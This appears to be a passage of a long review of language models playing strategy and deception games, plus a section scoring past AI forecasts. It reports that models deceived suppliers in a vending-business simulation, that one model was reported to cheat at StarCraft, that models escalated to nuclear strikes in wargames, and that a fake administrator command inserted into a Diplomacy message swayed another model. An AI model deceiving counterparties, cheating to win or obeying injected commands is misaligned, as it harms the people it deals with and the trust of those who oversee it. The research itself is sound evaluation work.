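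Bianchi and colleagues also told one copy of GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, which raised its payoffs by 20% against an ordinary copy. The prompt supplied the aim of deceiving, and the gain depended as much on the other copy's gullibility as on how well the first one acted. Telling GPT-4 to be cunning and insulting raised its share of wins in the ultimatum game to 82%, but its average payoff hardly changed because more of the talks collapsed.

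Other tests found similar weaknesses. GPT-4 led on many of the component tasks in Kwon, Weiss and colleagues' *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), but had trouble making subjective judgements and writing replies that gave it a strategic advantage. In Duan and colleagues' bargaining game, GPT-4 often failed to reach an agreement.

### Simulated wars

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries, some of which wanted to change the world order. In each run, the same model controlled all eight. On each of 14 turns, every country could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation. They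 ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

They sorted the actions into six levels of severity, numbered *x* = 1 to 6, and gave each action 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4 points. De-escalation therefore scores −2, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. The results below are for the neutral start, with scores averaged over countries and turns.

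| Model | Escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 before training on human feedback | 19.1 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

None of the models showed a statistically significant reduction in tensions from any starting point, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5's escalation score in the neutral runs rose 156%, from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn.

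Rivera and colleagues call the lack of de-escalation unusual compared with people, who were more cautious in earlier wargames. No people played this one, so differences in the rules or scenario could explain some of the gap. The simulation also has no winner, so a high score for violence doesn't mean that a model played badly. A country might gain by arming itself, for example, if its neighbours were about to attack.

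The untuned GPT-4 offers little support for such a charitable reading. It once justified a nuclear strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The released GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks from any of the three starting points. The two versions received slightly different prompts, but further training probably explains most of the difference in behavior. That training barely changed GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams, so nobody could have predicted from exam scores how differently the two versions would behave in a crisis.

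## How well do today's language models play games of strategy and deception?

Language models released in 2025 and 2026 play strategy games much better than GPT-4 did. They can finish a whole game of Diplomacy, and in one social deduction game similar to *Hoodwinked*, they successfully carried out a plan that involved sacrificing a teammate. But nearly all the tests match models against other models, so the results show how the models rank against each other, not how well they would play against people.

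Testing a language model on a game requires a *harness*, the software and prompts that present the game to the model as text and turn its replies into moves. Experiments with Diplomacy show that the harness can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Diplomacy without special training

Cicero had a separate planner and had learned from tens of thousands of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including private messages, without training on it. For each of the model's units, the harness lists the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres it could capture and the legal orders. The model also keeps a private diary and rates each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

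In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. The players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and no game ran past 1925. France's score was

score = *Y* + *C* + *W*

where *Y* is the year in which France was eliminated (or 1925 if it survived), *C* is its final number of supply centres, and *W* is the number of years before 1925 in which it won, if it did. Surviving to 1925 with 10 centres scores 1935, and winning in 1915 with 18 centres scores 1953.

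Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. But the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, even though the harness had given them a list of legal orders.

Changing the prompt made a large difference. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, at first told its units to hold their positions in 58.9% of its orders, which rarely gains anything in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand attacks and describe holding as a sure way to lose, and the rate fell to 24.1%. With the same change, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 of 10 games as France to 9 of 10. The main test used the plainer prompts, so the six opponents were probably passive too. A high score against them is therefore weak evidence of skill against an active player.

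Duffy and colleagues also ran the test without messages to see how communication affected the results. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 in the full game. They suggest that friendly relations held o3 back in the full game because it hesitated to take territory from its allies. The 3.1-point gap is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.021), but the 0.65-point gap is so uncertain (*p* = 0.79) that the two gaps may not really differ.

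A separate experiment tested persuasion by having a model play Turkey when every other power regarded it as an enemy. The model had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Duffy and colleagues told it which method to use and ran each method 20 times, with Mistral-Small playing the other six powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command from an administrator, inserted into an ordinary message, worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted relations more than twice as far. A person would be unlikely to obey such a command, so the results reflect Mistral-Small's gullibility as much as the persuaders' skill.

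### Do models negotiate like people?

No people played in those Diplomacy games, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' messages with human ones. A language model labelled the messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. Its labels matched those of three experts more closely than crowdworkers' labels did.

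In the human games, all eight tactics correlated positively with gaining supply centres. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. These correlations are weak, as even 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in players' gains. The tactics may not have caused the gains, because a player with a strong position has more to offer and may find it easier to strike deals.

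Li and colleagues then took 1,000 moments from human games and had three small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, answer the last message in place of the person who had received it. They measured how far each model's style was from the human one with

*d* = √[(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (*m*<sub>8</sub> − *h*<sub>8</sub>)²]

where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the model used tactic *i* per sentence and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often people did. The largest model, Magistral, came closest. A model that had learned mainly from worked solutions in mathematics and coding was furthest away. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal opinions.

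Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three models closer to the human style. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helped them win. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Cicero won most of its games against people who were better at persuasion.

### Chess and the Elo scale

The largest set of results comes from Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind built with Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments in chess, poker and Werewolf between models available in February 2026. Eleven models played chess, and each pair played 40 games.

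The chess results are Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the score A should expect against B, counting a draw as half a win, is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

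Game Arena gives its weakest chess player, DeepSeek V3.2, a rating of zero. On that scale, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1325 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is rated 933, so Gemini should score about 91% against GPT-5.2. These ratings can't be compared with the ratings chess federations give people, because the two scales have different zero points.

To connect the scales, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also played the models against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at several strength settings. They took approximate ratings for these settings from a list for chess engines. They describe the calibration as approximate and less reliable for models outside the range of the settings. The paper gives only the relative ratings, so it does not show that any model plays at the level of a particular group of people.

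The ratings partly measure whether a model can keep track of the pieces. The harness gives the current position and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves. If a model proposes an illegal move, the harness prompts it for another without identifying the error, and a fourth failure on the same turn loses the game. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five and often more than ten. A common mistake was to leave the king in check.

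Most of the weaker models' retries came in the second half of the game. Stockfish's analysis of the positions also shows the models about level in the opening, with the stronger ones pulling ahead later. Memorised openings probably explain some of this. All the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament starting from 20 common openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

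### Poker without the specialised programs

Ten of the models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game Libratus played. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played every deal twice and swapped cards the second time. The prompt, which professional players helped write, included instructions to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits.

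The models played in blocks of 100 hands and could read the full history of the block. After each hand, the harness revealed both players' cards, even if one had folded. This made it easier to work out how often an opponent was bluffing, because in an ordinary game a player who folds to a bluff may never find out.

GPT-5.2 won, gaining an average of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and was the only model to beat every opponent. Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player, lost an average of 15.2. Its main weakness seems to have been caution. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 43.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2.

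Playing more hands was not enough by itself, however. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it was first to act, and lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. It would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands because the compulsory bets average three quarters of a big blind.

GPT-5.2's margin is about three times Libratus's 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, but Libratus was playing professionals who specialised in this form of poker. GPT-5.2's larger margin may partly reflect weak opponents, since GPT-5 mini's results show how weak some of them were.

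The ranking also depends on who takes part. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps because Gemini folded so often to its constant raising. Grok 4 finished third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and much of its profit came from large wins against the weaker ones. These results suggest that several of the models were far from equilibrium, since a player close to it would not lose much to any particular style.

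### Werewolf

In Werewolf, players have to talk, whereas in poker they can bluff only through their bets. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. The other six are villagers, including a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. During the day, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. The villagers win by banishing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

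The researchers had to change the usual rules because the villagers had too easy a strategy: the Seer could reveal themselves at once, and the Doctor could then protect them every night. Under the usual rules, the villagers won 73.4% of 500 games between copies of Gemini 3 Pro. The new rules stop the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row, and nobody leaves the game after a tied vote. With these and other changes, the villagers won 56.7%.

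A model's overall win rate mixes its own skill with the luck of its role and teammates. The researchers therefore compared models role by role:

*u* = *v*(A, *r*) − *v*(B, *r*)

Here *v*(A, *r*) is model A's win rate in role *r*. The method gives more weight to roles that separate the models clearly and less to noisy results. Over 31,472 games between eight models, Gemini 3 Pro came first and did well as both a werewolf and a villager. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the Seer, who has to share what they know without attracting suspicion.

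The gaps between models were much smaller in Werewolf than in chess. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 mini by 800 Elo points in chess, an expected score of 99%, and by 151 points in Werewolf, an expected score of about 70%. One player among eight has limited control over the result, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the models were nearly equal at deceiving people or seeing through lies.

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes an earlier Werewolf tournament, in which each of seven models played ten matches against every other. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, which works out to 58 of 60. This result was much more lopsided than Game Arena's, though the two tournaments had different opponents and rules.

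### Is a good chess player also a good bluffer?

Game Arena had nearly the same group of models play three games, so its results can show whether models that play one game well also tend to play the others well.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 124 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
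| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

For the models that played both games, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.16 between chess and poker. These figures are rough because they come from only eight to ten models, but they give little support to the idea that a single strategic ability determines how well a model plays all three games. The best chess player lost money at poker, which also counts against that idea.

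Some of the differences may come from habits rather than ability. Gemini 3 Pro might do much better at poker with a prompt that discouraged folding, as Devstral-Small did at Diplomacy with a prompt that discouraged holding. But a prompt that tells a model when to be less cautious supplies part of the strategy.

### Lying as a team

The models in Game Arena were already old by the autumn of 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, tested newer ones on *Blood on the Clocktower*, a game like Werewolf but more complicated (*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, 2026). He spent about $20,000 on the project, called Clocktower Bench. The evil players know one another, and one of them is the Demon, who kills somebody each night. The good players try to find and execute the Demon. Most characters have a special power, and some of the information the good players receive may be false.

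The ranking rests on 386 games, in each of which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, finished about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, Astra should win

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−430/400</sup>) = 1 / 1.084 = 92%

of its games against Opus 4.6. This is a large gain for seven months. In O'Gara's 2023 tests of a similar game, GPT-4 had been no clear improvement on GPT-3.5 as the killer.

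In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who gets clues about who is evil. The Baron, another evil player whose power did not depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Baron said it was "expendable" and that the Undertaker, a good player who learns the identity of executed players, might confirm the accusation.

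The good players executed the Baron, and the Undertaker announced that the accusation was correct. The good players took this as proof of the Demon's claim to be the Investigator. The Demon became the most trusted player and kept killing until evil won.

The scheme worked because the Undertaker told the truth. The evil players had to predict what the Undertaker would learn and what everyone else would conclude from it. GPT-4 often failed at a simpler problem of this kind, Hagendorff's test about a burglar who expects a trick. The Baron also stated the accusation's purpose in advance, so the deception was deliberate. But Patel picked the game because it was impressive, so it does not show how often such schemes succeed.

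Astra may not be the best liar despite its lead, because a single rating combines the good and evil roles, and a model can reach the top mainly by being hard to fool. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish summary of Patel's results, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equally good on the evil team. OpenAI's advantage came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence.

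The design probably also makes teamwork easier than it would be among people. An evil player whose teammates are copies of itself can guess what they will do, as copies of DORA could in Diplomacy. Clocktower Bench does not show how well Astra would conspire with a partner who reasons differently.

### Deception in a simulated business

A player has to lie to win as the Demon or a werewolf, so success in those roles shows that a model can deceive, but not that it tends to. A business simulation gives models more choice about whether to lie. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can.

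GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, averaged $14,428 over six solo runs, against $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The three then competed at the same location, and Sol won three of four games. If all three were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games about a third of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence. Sol's large lead in the solo runs makes luck a less likely explanation.

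The models did not collude, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The instruction to make money gave the models a motive, but they could also have made money by trading honestly. These cases are therefore better evidence of a tendency to deceive than a win at Werewolf is.

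### Longer games

A model can plan a clever trick and still miss a slow change in the game. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by a developer who builds AI for governments, describes one game of *Civilization* played by an AI agent. Players develop a society over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways. By the middle of the game, the agent had the strongest trade network, allies on every border and a good chance of a diplomatic victory.

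Meanwhile, French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about 100 turns. The agent noticed too late to stop it peacefully, and on turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France won anyway, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

One game cannot show how often models make this mistake. But Patel also saw limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning in *Blood on the Clocktower*, though they carried out elaborate bluffs. The mistake and these limits both fit the evidence from chess, where the weaker models fell behind after the opening.

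### StarCraft against human-written programs

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) comes closest to testing models against human opponents, although no person plays in it. Each model has one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the real-time strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The model can run practice games and revise its bot. McPheeters then tests the finished bot against a roster that includes strong bots written by people, and averages the results of five attempts per model.

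GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. It won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. McPheeters points out that the one-hour limit is part of the reason. But the games used only three two-player maps, and real bot tournaments are considerably harder.

The result partly measures programming skill, since the model makes no decisions during the game. It also measures how well a model learns from losing. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest bots on the roster.

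Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a report by the games website Kotaku that Astra "opted to cheat" while struggling to keep up in an earlier StarSkirmish contest. Winning by cheating doesn't show skill at the game, so anyone who uses a win rate to measure strategy also has to check how the model won.

### Which results involve people?

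None of the rankings comes from games against people. Some of the tests involve people indirectly, because people wrote the messages used for comparison or the rival programs.

| Test | What the models faced | Amount of play | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy (Duffy and colleagues) | Six copies of one small model | 20 games per model | None |
| Negotiation tactics (Li and colleagues) | Messages to answer, with no game to win | 1,000 moments from old games | Their messages are the standard of comparison |
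| Chess (Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues) | Other models, plus Stockfish for calibration | 40 games per pair | None |
| Poker (Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues) | Other models | 20,000 hands per pair | Professionals helped write the prompt |
| Werewolf (Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues) | Other models | 31,472 games in all | None |
| *Blood on the Clocktower* (Patel) | Other models | 386 games in all | None |
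| Vending machines (Andon Labs) | Two other models | Four games | None |
| *StarCraft* (McPheeters) | Other programs | Five bots per model | They wrote the strongest opponents |

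## Did forecasters expect these gains?

Between 2021 and 2025, most people who made numerical forecasts of AI test scores underestimated them, especially in mathematics. Forecasts about AI doing whole jobs or becoming human-like have more often been too optimistic.

### Forecasts on record

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the MATH and MMLU tests, paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a website where people earn money for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the first two years of results with these and other forecasts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts in the subject and others superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. Its organisers scored the first answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters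 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts.

Some individuals also published numerical forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recorded a disagreement with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). The writer Benjamin Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

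| Question | Asked | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition score, June 2022 | August 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Score on images altered to fool the system, June 2022 | August 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
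| Olympiad gold by 2025 | November 2021 | Christiano: under 8%; Yudkowsky: at least 16% | Gold in July 2025 | Both thought it unlikely |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3%; experts: 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 | Both groups thought it unlikely |
| Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | October 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | About 19 years too late |
| Solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | October 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | About 24 years too late |
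| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | August 2025 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | At least 62 points too low |

### Why the MATH forecast missed

Hypermind's forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 52% by June 2025. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the test, had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Google's Minerva, a language model with further training on mathematical text, reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years before the forecast's date.

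Minerva's result came out on the day the 2022 question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have looked far better, but the three-year gap would have hardly changed.

The forecasters had some excuses. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which faced no such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, but Minerva reached that score in 2022.

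Forecasts improved in the second year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a higher score a 59% chance. The actual MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting website, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

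*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the experiment showed that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is weaker than this suggests. Steinhardt's first-year impression of experts came from informal conversations, and the experts who registered numerical forecasts the next year did better than the superforecasters.

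### The odds on Olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement was about whether an AI system built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. They agreed to score the outcome in bits. If Yudkowsky gave the actual outcome a probability *p*<sub>Y</sub> and Christiano gave it *p*<sub>C</sub>, then Yudkowsky gains

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>Y</sub>/*p*<sub>C</sub>)

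Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so that result would earn Yudkowsky log<sub>2</sub>(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would gain only log<sub>2</sub>(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, because both expected that outcome. On the same terms, the tournament's superforecasters would have lost 2.8 bits to Yudkowsky after a gold medal.

Christiano conceded after the 2025 Olympiad. The 8% forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve. Christiano had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Still, he had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

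The tournament offers better evidence of a pattern because it included several questions about AI. On MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on these AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons.

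### What AI researchers expected

Grace and colleagues asked researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could achieve them within a year if it chose to. The researchers estimated that solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was 27 years away. In a similar survey in December 2024, according to Todd, the median estimate was even later, about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though validating the result could take several years. Even if that result doesn't hold up, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had already settled a long-standing problem earlier that year.

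Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The date for publishable theorems is less exact. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* scores ten forecasts from January 2026, including one that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author first judged this forecast wrong, then found the case more ambiguous. But the survey asked only whether the theorems would be publishable, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 is a good candidate.

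The size of these errors also depends on how the researchers phrased their questions. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability of an event by a fixed year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a fixed probability. The estimated time until an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 34 years with the first wording and 17 with the second. An average of such different answers is a poor guide to a particular year, but neither wording would have reduced the 27-year estimate for a Millennium problem to three years.

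### Extending the line from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay instead made its forecasts by extending recent trends in computing power and algorithms. Some of those forecasts can now be scored, though the hardware evidence below goes only to mid-2025.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power used to train leading models grows about 3.2-fold a year | By mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 was above the line, but several other leading models were up to three times below it | Somewhat too fast |
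| The largest cluster has about a million top-end chips in 2026, which implies 300,000 by mid-2025 | 100,000 to 150,000 by mid-2025 | Too fast |
| AI investment doubles each year to about $500 billion in 2026, which implies about $300 billion in 2025 | Four American companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, mostly on AI | About right |
| Annual AI revenue at a leading company reaches $100 billion by mid-2026 | Anthropic's was about $65 billion in September 2026 | Too fast |
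| Models can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | In November 2026, METR found models much better at checkable tasks than at designing useful new tests | Still open |

Aschenbrenner called the last forecast "strikingly plausible" rather than certain. Eight months before his essay, Grace and colleagues had surveyed AI researchers, who expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. The essay's related forecast, that AI would go from the level of a bright high-school student to that of an expert, has come true in mathematics. METR's findings suggest that models have not made the same leap in work that depends on judgement.

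Time horizons allow a more direct test of extrapolation. METR's figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 imply one doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, GPT-4's five minutes in March 2023 would have doubled five times by February 2026:

5 minutes × 2<sup>5</sup> = 160 minutes

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. Even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is twice the extrapolated figure. A forecaster who extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would therefore have underestimated progress on software tasks, but would have come closer than one who assumed a slowdown.

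### Todd's review

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Much of the comparison uses a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. At the time, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. AI reached three hours in April.

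Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress followed the new one. He also misread what small gains on a hard test imply. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of answering a question correctly, from 1:49 to 1:24. In odds terms, that is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:4.

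The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is too strong for forecasts made only a year ahead. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research engineering, close on tests of computer use and software repair, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. People who answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, so they may forecast it better than most.

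### Forecasts that proved too fast

Optimistic forecasts about AI are as old as the field. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) supplies the first four examples below.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Herbert Simon and Allen Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Not by 1985 |
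| A machine has the general intelligence of an average person (Marvin Minsky) | 1970 | 1973–1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Computers have human-like abilities (Hans Moravec) | 1988 | About 2010 | Not by 2010 |
| AI advances at the pace of the scenario *AI 2027* | 2025 | Through 2025 | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% |

*AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared how long each measured change took with how long the scenario had allowed. Overall, progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, so a change due after 12 months would take about 18. They calculated that this pace would move the scenario's final leap to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, they judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, and Todd points out that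 the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure.

More recent misses concern jobs and general intelligence. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of its five settled forecasts as correct, that of an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses are Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Some of these are hard to grade. For example, "join the workforce" could mean anything from a few trial projects to replacing employees.

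Neither collection can show how often optimistic forecasts fail, because the ledger covers "the loudest public predictions" and the archive is meant to collect predictions that turned out wrong.

### Milestones chosen afterwards

Lists of AI's successes have the opposite bias. If 40 tasks each have an even chance of being solved earlier than experts expect, about 20 will be solved early. A writer who lists only those 20 can make AI seem to beat expectations every time, even though the experts were right on average.

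The remedy is to use a list chosen in advance. Steinhardt's four tests are a short list of this kind, and AI beat the forecasts on three and fell short on one. A longer list is the 32 tasks that AI Impacts has kept in its surveys since 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their expected dates earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11. If each task were equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would move earlier about 5.5% of the time, so the count alone is only modest evidence of surprise. The average date moved one year earlier, with a standard error of 0.18 years, which is harder to attribute to chance. But these are changes in opinion during the year ChatGPT became famous, and a general change of mood could have moved many answers at once.

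People put probabilities on MATH, MMLU and Olympiad gold before the results, so hindsight cannot explain those misses. Hindsight is still a fair objection to the usual list of milestones, because none of the forecasts above named the bar exam or protein structures. Most of the largest errors concern mathematics, so they are closer to one big surprise about that field than to several independent ones.

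### Clear scores and harder questions

Another objection is that AI may improve faster on tests with clear scores than at skills that are hard to score. Developers can train directly for tests, and forecasters ask about them because the results will be indisputable. The record partly supports this. Most forecasts that underestimated progress were about tests, while most that overestimated it were about doing a whole job or matching human intelligence. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

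The contrast between the two kinds of forecast may partly reflect who made them. Company leaders and AI pioneers made many of the bold predictions about jobs, while panels answered the questions about tests.

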